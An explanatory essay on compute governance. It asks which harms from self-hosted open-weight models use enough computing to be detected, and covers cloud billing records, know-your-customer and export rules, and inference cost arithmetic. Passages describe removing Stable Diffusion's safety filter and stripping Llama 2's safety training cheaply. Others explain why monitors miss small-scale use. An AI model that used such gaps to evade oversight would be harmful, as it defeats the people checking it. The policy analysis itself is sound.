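# Which Harms from Self-Hosted AI Models Need Enough Computing Power to Be Detected

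## Running open models privately, and why scale was expected to matter

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, alter them and run the model. Self-hosting means running it on hardware one owns or rents, instead of through the developer's service. Many people have ordinary reasons to self-host. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. In the survey for the report, 79 percent of developers used open models.

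A fraudster or a would-be poisoner can download the same files, and the developer will not see what they ask the model. They still need computing power, however. Using many chips for weeks leaves traces in purchases, cloud bills and electricity use, but generating a handful of answers leaves almost none. Two groups of researchers pointed out this difference in 2023 and 2024, but they did not work out which harms would leave such traces.

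### What a download takes out of the developer's hands

AI uses computing for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights by running vast amounts of text or images through it. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, which happens with every request. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and each token requires a certain amount of arithmetic. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Accelerators are chips built to carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The most familiar kind is the graphics processor, or GPU.

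Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) give the example of Llama 2, which Meta released for download that July, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Training the largest version took 1.72 million GPU-hours, which they estimated cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. The finished weights came to about 129 gigabytes and fitted on two data-centre GPUs, which anyone could rent for about $2 an hour each. Training the model on those two GPUs would have taken about 98 years. Running it on them cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt (about a thousand tokens), or between $2 and $60 for a thousand such prompts.

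Somebody who uses a model through the developer's service has an account, and every request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer can log requests, filter answers and close the account. It can also inspect the data when a customer fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on examples the customer chooses. The developer can do all this because these users reach the weights only through its service. A user who has the weights needs only inference code, the program that runs the model, and Seger and colleagues point out that users can write this themselves or have a chatbot write it. With free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, they no longer need to. These programs run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware, so the developer has no account to ban and no record of the requests. Gomes observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*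 (2026) that this separates inference from the cloud and the monitoring that happens there.

Other parties can still observe some uses of open-weight models. Many companies host these models and sell access to them, and they can read requests much as the original developer could. A user who rents a bare server and installs the model on it is harder to monitor. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, said in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) that a cloud provider sees little beyond how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours. When a user runs the model on a machine at home, no provider is involved.

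Developers also cannot rely on safeguards included in the download. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came with a safety filter that users could remove by deleting a single line of code. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests holds up only slightly better. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples can undo current methods of making such training resist tampering within minutes. The institute, a government body, sees more promise in leaving hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model learns little dangerous information. In its experiments with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this resisted later tampering more than ten times as well as defences added after training. But developers have to do this before release, because afterwards they can slow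 the model's spread by taking the file down but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### Why attention turned to chips

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI through the chips, data centres and cloud services it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make computing easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people). Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes.

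In their account, computing is detectable because frontier AI needs so much of it in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits. Computing is also excludable, because only one party can use a given chip at a time and whoever holds the chip can deny others access, whereas a published algorithm or data set can be copied without limit. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and each chip has a known speed. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

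Only large installations are detectable in this sense. The cluster draws 25 megawatts, but by the same figures a single server with eight accelerators draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten American homes. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, and with a home computer that is the user. When Wiblin and Harris published their interview, AI chips were sold openly and nobody tracked them, so there was no official count to rely on.

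This is one reason Sastry and colleagues argued that rules on the use of AI would fail without rules on its development. Training a frontier model in 2023 meant ordering more than a thousand chips for a couple of months, and Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations in the world were doing it, and probably fewer than 30, which is few enough for an authority to monitor. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, took this approach by requiring American companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much computing power would have cost at least $100 million. But a single copy of a finished model needs so little that they thought it extremely difficult to find out which computers are running it. They added that the size of a deployment can be a poor guide to its danger, because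 somebody could use a model on one small installation to design a new pathogen, and the design could then spread across the world.

Publishing a model's weights removes much of the benefit of monitoring its development. Sastry and colleagues compare training to uranium enrichment, a long and expensive process whose output authorities can guard. Someone with only the blueprint for a bomb still lacks the enriched uranium, which is the hard part to obtain. A trained model is more like the enriched uranium than the blueprint, except that anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that once the weights are public, a person with moderate machine learning skill can skip the computing that training requires. Authorities that want to detect misuse by tracking computing can then monitor only inference.

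### Few answers or many machines

Seger and colleagues briefly suggested that harms might differ in how much inference they need. They were explaining why it isn't very reassuring that few people have the skill and hardware to run the best models. Running a trained model at a small scale takes little computing, they wrote, and running it at a very large scale takes a lot, but "large-scale runs may not be required for impactful misuses of a model". Their example was an attacker who needs to find only one critical vulnerability to disrupt a piece of infrastructure.

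I would be a stretch to treat that example as settling the matter.

An attacker who needs only one vulnerability may still have to run a model for days, over thousands of attempts, to find it. Seger and colleagues called the scenario conceivable but did not estimate how much computing it would take. The point holds better for a recipe or a faked photograph, where one output can do the damage by itself.

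Sastry and colleagues came to a similar view while arguing for compute governance. They held that a model's impact tends to grow with the computing used to run it, because a model that serves more people does more good and more harm. They qualified this, since some requests and some users carry far more risk than others. They also described ways in which danger can arise with little computing. Some specialised models need little even for training. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Large general models take a lot of computing to train but little to run or alter afterwards, and Sastry and colleagues cite a team that stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 with one GPU and $200. They concluded that compute governance could not reliably "reach" the machines needed to build low-compute models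 or to run a few copies of a model, and that other policies would have to deal with those cases.

They then proposed exempting small-scale hardware, including consumer computers and chips not meant for AI, from most of the controls they discussed. Privacy was a large part of the reason, because people now conduct most of their lives through computers, and monitoring those machines would expose a great deal that does not concern a regulator. The exemption also looked practical at the time. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a regulator could concentrate on a small and distinctive group. They accepted that many capabilities, including risky ones, will in time become achievable on "ungovernable" compute, and they wanted society to use the large, governable machines to build defences before that happens.

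They wrote that even when a model's weights are public, authorities could still detect who has or uses the largest capacity for inference, and that this may correlate with risk. Watching the biggest users of inference is a sensible way to look for a harm that takes thousands of accelerators, but an authority could watch every large data centre in the world and miss a harm that takes only two. Existing law offers little help with these smaller cases. Gomes notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model to be especially risky when its training took more than 10^25 operations, a test that suits the companies training the largest models but gives regulators little power over smaller models that people adapt and run at home.

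### What people can download at the end of 2026

Seger and colleagues judged that AI had arguably not yet crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, but downloadable models have improved a great deal since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model to have matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026 on its own index. The gap is wider in computer security, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, about half a year behind closed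 models.

These comparisons measure open models' test scores against those of models on public sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For misuse, what open models can do matters more than how far behind they are. If the scores are a fair guide, somebody can now use a private machine, with the safeguards removed, to do whatever the best models on sale could do at the start of September 2026.

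The strongest models need one or more servers rather than a home computer. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best scores available at each level of hardware on an index that combines many tests. The best score on one server was ten points below the top, and the best on one GPU was twenty-three below. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It warned, however, that developers often tune small models to the tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer.

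An activity's compute footprint is the set of traces its computing leaves, such as chip purchases, cloud bills and power draw. A harm is detectable if that footprint is large or distinctive enough for an authority or a cloud provider to pick out. They might notice only that somebody is using a lot of computing, or they might also recognise the work as AI inference, or even learn what it is for. How much they are likely to learn depends on more than the total amount of computing. A thousand chips can do the same work in one day as one chip in nearly three years, and the thousand chips will stand out far more if a newcomer rents them than if a company that already owns fifty thousand sets them aside. Assessing a harm therefore means asking how much computing it takes, over how long, who controls that computing, and whether anyone would see it.

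## What makes computing visible to an authority

Detecting a suspicious use of computing can mean finding out whether a large computation is taking place, who is behind it, whether it is AI inference, or whether it is doing harm. Suppose a warehouse holds a hundred servers with eight accelerators each. The electricity meter shows that something inside draws a megawatt day and night, and the lease names a firm. An engineer who could measure how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them might conclude that they are running a language model. If the model is writing insurance letters, someone has to read them to find out whether they are fraudulent.

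An authority may detect the computing, its type, its purpose or the person behind it, and can detect any one of these without the others, in any order. For example, a bank's report of a wave of fake invoices can reveal the purpose before anyone knows which computer wrote them. How much an authority can learn from the computing itself depends mostly on where the machine is and who owns it.

### A computer at home

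A person who runs a model at home leaves a receipt for the graphics card, a download record on the site that hosts the weights, and a slightly higher electricity bill. These traces are weak evidence of harmful use, because shops sell the same cards for video games and most people who download weights have ordinary uses for them. Once downloaded, the model can run without an internet connection, so there may be no traffic to observe. A gaming computer at full load draws about as much power as a small electric heater, and even an eight-accelerator server draws only about as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

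Police who seize the computer may learn everything at once, including what its owner asked the model. But they will have found it through something other than the computing, such as a victim's complaint or an informant.

Proposals for monitoring inference mostly leave out self-hosted models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, based on what large commercial providers do. It lists consumer hardware and privately run open-weight models as limits on the ratings' scope. Sastry and colleagues proposed an exemption for consumer computers, which would deliberately keep those computers outside monitoring.

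### Rented accelerators

Companies that rent out computing power already keep records because they have to bill customers, maintain their machines and catch fraud. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined how a government could use those records. They interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several more, then sorted the records partly by how easily a customer could falsify them.

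Of the information a computing provider holds about a customer, names, addresses and card details are the least reliable, because the customer can fake much of it. Billing data are far more reliable, because the provider itself measures which machines a customer has and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues thought it highly difficult or impossible for the customer to alter those measurements. Providers also track power draw and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters healthy, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally look at the customer's code or data, which for a language model would include the prompts and the answers.

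Heim and colleagues judged identity checks likely to be feasible for customers who want very large amounts of computing. These customers are few, so a provider can afford what banks call enhanced due diligence, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns a company. They expected that such checks might be needed for a well-resourced customer who was hiding their identity. A provider could hardly do the same for everyone who rents a single server. For those customers it has a card number and a scanned document, and their reliability depends on how carefully someone checks them.

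**Quantity.** Counting operations is easier. The simplest method uses only the bill:

operations = number of accelerators × peak operations per second × seconds rented × share of the peak in use

The provider has to assume how heavily the chips are used, unless it reads the counters on the chips or estimates activity from their power draw. The resulting estimate of operations is an upper limit for any single job, because a customer may run several jobs or leave the chips idle. Heim and colleagues calculated that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100 accelerators running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak. At the same utilization, a customer who rents one eight-accelerator server for 90 days would perform 1/7,500 as many operations. The provider can calculate this smaller figure just as precisely from its billing records, but has no particular reason to look at it.

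A very large training run has a recognisable pattern. It keeps tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy, moves data between them in regular ways and exchanges little with the internet. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably recognise large-scale training and large-scale inference from records of such activity. They cite published measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on accelerators. Classifiers trained on that data could sort AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy.

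The researchers gave good reasons not to rely on the 95 percent figure. They had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were more uniform than those of paying customers. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when each mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier companion to the paper on inference, that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who are trying to mislead them.

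The method also depends on discarding the vast majority of jobs by size alone before classifying the rest. Heim and colleagues could do this because they wanted to find developers of the most advanced models. The same filter applied to inference would miss every harm that needs only a few servers.

Providers' records do not show what a computing job is for. Heim and colleagues found that providers cannot currently check which model a customer runs, or on what data, without looking directly at the customer's code or data. Providers' terms generally forbid this unless the law compels it or the health of the cluster requires it. Heim and colleagues did not want to change those terms and placed their hopes in confidential computing, in which a sealed area of the chip certifies a chosen fact about a job, such as that the customer ran a particular safety test, and keeps everything else secret.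 This helps customers who want to prove something about their work, but a fraudster has no reason to volunteer such proof, and the same technology hides the rest of the job from the provider.

A provider can usually tell how much computing a customer used, and can often name the customer. It may be able to recognise inference if there is a lot of it, but it cannot see what the computing is for. The records may be more useful after a harm than before it. If investigators have a suspect or a date, billing data can connect a machine to an account, and Heim and colleagues list this kind of tracing among the main reasons to keep records.

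#### Know-your-customer rules and inference

Know-your-customer rules require businesses to verify their clients' identities, as banks must. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed extending these rules to companies that rent out AI computing. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify customers before giving them access to advanced chips. Egan and Heim argued that controls work better on rentals than on sales, because a provider always knows how much computing a customer is using and can cut off access at any moment, while an exported chip cannot be recalled.

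Egan and Heim's scheme would set a threshold for the total operations a customer uses, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it already bills. Providers would check customers above the threshold, keep records and report those who matched a high-risk profile. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. The scheme is meant to identify developers of the most advanced models without burdening other customers. The paper excludes large-scale inference.

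Inference has received more attention since then, and Ansari's results seem encouraging at first. Of the twenty mechanisms Ansari assessed, fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and can trace requests to an account. Recognising the kind of work from the parts of a model that each request activates is perhaps two or three years away. Measuring the energy used by each inference for oversight is still speculative, because no provider offers it. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed on five, which is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is small.

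These facts are mostly about companies that run the model for the customer. A provider that rents out a bare server doesn't count tokens and can measure only chip-hours. Ansari also considered whom each mechanism would work against, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it. Token counting was adequate in three of the twelve combinations. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and in general the readiness ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates. With self-hosting, the deployer and the user are the same person, so if the user is malicious, the deployer will not cooperate.

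Requests to a hosted model are easier to investigate while the provider still has logs of them. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. If a harm is discovered later than that, the logs of the requests that led to it may already be gone.

### A privately owned cluster

The owner of a cluster sends no bills and reports to no provider, so an authority has to rely on what it can see from outside: the purchase and delivery of the chips, the building, and its electricity supply. These are hard to hide for a cluster of 20,000 accelerators that draws 25 megawatts. Ansari notes that facilities already meter their power, that an inspector could use the readings to roughly estimate the number of operations performed, and that infrared imaging can find undeclared data centres by their heat.

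These signs weaken quickly as the cluster shrinks. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training the language model BLOOM. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what fifteen modern eight-accelerator servers draw and less than many large supermarkets use. A cluster of that size could run an open-weight model around the clock inside an ordinary commercial building.

Power readings also leave the type of computing in doubt. Ansari points out that AI training can look much like a climate simulation or a financial model on a power meter, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Heim and colleagues, however, cite experiments that identified types of workload from power draw alone, about as accurately as the classifiers described above. But the experimenters mostly knew what they had run, whereas a whole building's meter measures the combined power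 draw of many jobs, the lights and the cooling.

Better evidence would have to come from the chips. An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use, but its makers designed those counters to find faults, and the owner can access them through the firmware. No meter exists yet that the owner could not tamper with. Ansari reports one estimate that developing such a meter would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one.

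Purchases are a better clue, but mainly when the buyer is new to computing. One person can also run inference on many machines in different places, so the total measured at one site may understate how much computing that person is using.

### What the law required at the end of 2026

Most existing rules concern training, including the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in President Biden's 2023 order, which has been revoked. The order separately required reports on any cluster with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach that level. Ansari reviewed the European, American and British regimes in September 2026 and found that none imposed a duty on inference.

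Two months later the United States adopted a rule that partly does. It had previously restricted shipments of advanced chips but not their use from abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 government opinion, which held that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. A company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

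Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer and faster. Linked data centres count together, and those that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

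The rule counts computing capacity regardless of how the customer uses it, so it covers inference as well as training. It exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists the running of advanced models among the government's concerns and names cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. These provisions concern who the customer is and how much computing they have, and they do not cover domestic customers or foreign customers with only a few servers.

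An older European directive has a lower threshold. According to Heim and colleagues, it requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic and other figures. That is enough power for about 400 H100 accelerators. The directive has an environmental purpose, and an authority would learn from the reports that a site exists, but not what anyone does there.

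| Measure | What brings it into play | Rough size in H100s | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations | 6,000 for 90 days | In force |
| EU data-centre energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | 400 | In force |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies based in Macau or embargoed countries | 760 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
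| US executive order of 2023 | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 a second | 60,000 for 90 days, or a cluster of 100,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US customer-identification rule | Any foreign customer of an American cloud provider | No minimum | Proposed in 2024 |
| US Chip Security Act | Export of an advanced AI chip | No minimum | In negotiation for the defence bill |

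The lowest threshold in force is therefore about fifty servers. Someone who runs one server at home, or rents one in their own country, is far below it.

Only proposed rules would cover smaller amounts of computing. In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models. The reporting requirement was meant to carry out an order by President Biden that has since been revoked. Heim and colleagues mention criticism that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. The identity checks would have identified small foreign customers as well as large ones, but would not have shown what they were running.

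Other American measures use customer checks more narrowly. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed certain chip exports to China only if the buyer screened its remote users. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers would first need a reason to suspect misuse, and they seldom find one in their billing records.

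The Chip Security Act would require tracking of the chips themselves. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips as possible methods. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version applies to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and allows "periodic" audits. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move the chips beforehand.

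The bill was still pending in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the year-end defence package. If the Chip Security Act passes, it will help the government find smuggled chips, but the government can't tell from a chip's location whether the chip is running a customer-service model or an attack.

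Proposed treaties are more ambitious and further from working. Ansari's review includes an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" with a register of chips and limits on the operations they may perform. Ansari found that the tools such treaties need most, including meters on the chips, are the least mature. A limit on the size of clusters would be simpler to enforce at a declared site, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what they compute. Inspectors would still have to find undeclared sites, and a lower limit would make those sites harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

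### The trouble with rare offenders

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose that a cloud company has one million customers, of whom 100 are malicious, and that it has a test which flags 90 percent of the malicious customers and 1 percent of the rest. The company correctly flags 90 people. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. The share of alarms that are true is

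90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9 percent.

If each alarm took one working day to check, forty investigators would need a year to check them all, and more than 99 percent of the people they investigated would be innocent. For half the alarms to be correct, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. At the 5 percent error rate that worried Heim and colleagues, the company would flag around 50,000 innocent customers.

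The example also makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes a test for malicious use. A provider's records show only the amount of computing and perhaps its type, and ordinary businesses run larger workloads than many harmful campaigns would need.

Evidence from another source can make it much more likely that a flagged customer is malicious. If a second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, both tests would flag 81 malicious customers and about 100 innocent ones. A complaint from a bank or a victim might provide such independent evidence, but a second analysis of the same billing data would not. A provider's records are therefore likely to be more useful for following up leads than for producing them.

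Checking only large customers can also help. Suppose that 1,000 of the million customers rent a great deal of computing and that 10 of these are malicious. The same test now flags 9 malicious customers and about 10 innocent ones, so nearly half the alarms are correct. The proportion is this high because one in a hundred large customers is malicious, compared with one in ten thousand overall. But the company no longer checks the other 90 malicious customers, and if their activities need only a single server, they have no reason to rent enough computing to be checked.

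## How to estimate the computing a harm requires

Whether someone would be among a provider's large customers depends on how much computing their plan needs, which can be estimated before anyone has tried it. Puri, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, did this for several kinds of online fraud and propaganda in *Small models, big threats* (2026). For each kind, Puri took a historical case, broke it into the texts, images and recordings an AI model would have to produce, measured the computing for each on one chip and added up the results. Where a number was uncertain, such as the length of a post, Puri ran the calculation many times with different values.

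Starting from a real case fixes the scale of the estimate. A campaign of a million posts needs a thousand times as much computing as a campaign of a thousand, and nobody can tell which to plan for without a real case. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) would be good enough. For harms that need a larger model, it is easier to count tokens and convert them into machine time using published speeds.

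### Enough memory to load the model

Before a model can produce its first token, its weights have to fit into memory. This requirement is the same whether the user wants one answer or a billion. Roughly,

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

plus some room for the text the model is working on. Many recent models use four bits, or half a byte, per parameter.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Most published measurements are of its predecessor, Kimi K3, which came out in July and has the same number of parameters. Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, gives the actual size of K3's files as 1,561 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, more than enough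 for K3. Eight of the older B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short, so K3 needs a second server. Hyperstack, another rental company, needed 32 H100s to run K3, at $64 an hour.

Smaller models need much less computing power. *Mistral Large 4 vs Kolibri vs Beam* (Aleinikov, 2026) compares three open-weight models. Kolibri runs on a single GPU, while Beam (501 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 4 (a trillion) need a server with several. A user without enough GPU memory can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

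The memory a model needs determines the smallest installation that can run it, but not how long the installation has to run. Someone who wants one answer from K3.1 Pro needs a whole B300 server, but only briefly. Renting the server for an hour costs $34 at the retail price of $4.25 per accelerator-hour in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*.

### Counting tokens and arithmetic

The rest of the requirement grows with use. For a language model, the number of operations is approximately

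FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens

The 2 is there because each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Most large open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the weights form many separate blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. K3 has 896 experts and chooses 16 for each token. Lambda, a cloud company that has published instructions for running K3, puts the model's active parameters at about 104 billion. All 2.8 trillion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may go through different experts.

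The formula leaves out the computing needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant in very long texts. It is still accurate enough to compare activities whose computing requirements differ by factors of thousands.

Take a user who puts 100 million tokens, about 75 million words, through DeepSeek's V3 or R1. These open-weight models have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The arithmetic comes to

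2 × 37 billion × 100 million = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

Processing 100 million tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^18 operations on a DeepSeek model and 2.1 × 10^19 on K3. The European Union's training threshold of 10^25 operations is about 1.35 million times the first figure and 480,000 times the second. A user would have to process about 135 trillion tokens with the DeepSeek model to reach it, so a regulator who applied a limit of that size to inference would catch almost nobody.

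### From tokens to server time

Operations are a convenient unit for comparison with the law, but a poor guide to how long a machine will be busy, because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data. A better estimate treats the text a model reads (input) separately from the text it writes (output):

server time = input tokens ÷ reading speed + output tokens ÷ writing speed

Models process a prompt faster than they generate text. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the accelerator can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. The main limit is then the speed of its arithmetic. When generating text, the model has to produce tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before. If the accelerator is handling only one request, it has to fetch all the active weights from memory for every token, and the memory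 can't deliver them fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Serving many requests together recovers some of this wasted capacity. If a hundred requests each need their next token, the accelerator can fetch a block of weights once and use it for several of them. Each request takes somewhat longer, but total output rises steeply. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* reports that a server with eight Blackwell accelerators could produce over 250 tokens a second for one user, or over 30,000 a second in total. Mixture-of-experts models need more simultaneous requests to get the same benefit. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different requests use different experts, so the accelerator has to fetch more of the weights.

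The requests can all come from one person. A fraudster with ten thousand emails to write can have the model work on hundreds at once, and will get far more output from the server than someone who asks one question at a time.

Answers come quickly even when the model handles one question at a time. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a popular free program for running models, reports that K3 writes 118 tokens a second for a single user on sixteen GB300 accelerators. That is about 90 words a second, more than twenty times as fast as most people read. The speed rose to 370 tokens a second with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one.

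### A reference server

Converting tokens into server time requires a reading speed and a writing speed. The best-known figures come from DeepSeek, which published measurements of its own service in early 2025. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats the averages of 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens a second for each server.

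The input figure is more than twice the speed at which the service read new text, because it includes cache hits. A service often receives the same text again, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and can reuse the saved results of reading it. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives DeepSeek's figure without cache hits as 32,206 tokens a second, which means that 56 percent of the input came from the cache. The output figure does not need this correction.

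LMSYS, the group behind another free program for running models, also tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on twelve H100 servers. It reached 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per server. These speeds are higher partly because LMSYS tested reading and writing separately and kept the servers fully loaded, whereas a public service has quiet hours.

A reasonable reference server, based on DeepSeek's corrected figures, has eight accelerators and runs a model with 37 billion active parameters. It can read 32,200 new tokens a second or write 14,800. A server-day is the work one such server does in 24 hours, enough to read 2.8 billion tokens or write 1.3 billion.

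Suppose that 80 million of the 100 million tokens in the earlier example are input and 20 million are output. Then the server time is

80,000,000 ÷ 32,200 + 20,000,000 ÷ 14,800 = 2,485 + 1,351 = 3,836 seconds

That is 64 minutes, or 0.044 server-days. To reach 10^25 operations, the same server would have to write for about 290 years.

These speeds also show that writing text uses little of an accelerator's computing capacity. An H800 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). By the FLOP formula, a server writing 14,800 tokens a second uses about 7 percent of its eight chips' capacity. A provider that estimated operations from the bill and assumed the 34 percent typical of a large training run would get a number about five times too high.

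Speed depends on the hardware, and newer hardware runs the same model several times faster. vLLM (2026) measured each GB300 reading 22,476 tokens a second, so eight would read about 180,000 a second. LMSYS got only 5,700 output tokens a second from a server with H20s, a weaker chip.

Somebody who installs a very large model without much tuning will need far more server time. Lambda ran K3 on two B200 servers with 32 simultaneous requests, each with four times as much input as output. Together the servers generated 298 output tokens a second, or 9.3 per request. That setup would take 18.6 hours to process the 100 million tokens, or 1.55 server-days, which is 35 times the reference estimate. K3 has more active parameters, but that explains less than a factor of three. Most of the rest probably comes from the small number of simultaneous requests and the link between the servers. DeepSeek and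 LMSYS got their speeds by spreading one model over many servers, which a person with one or two machines cannot do.

| Measurement | Accelerators | Model | Input tokens a second | Output tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, early 2025 | H800 | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 32,206 | 14,800 |
| LMSYS, May 2025 | H100 | DeepSeek V3 | 52,300 | 22,300 |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | H20 | DeepSeek R1 | 16,500 | 5,700 |
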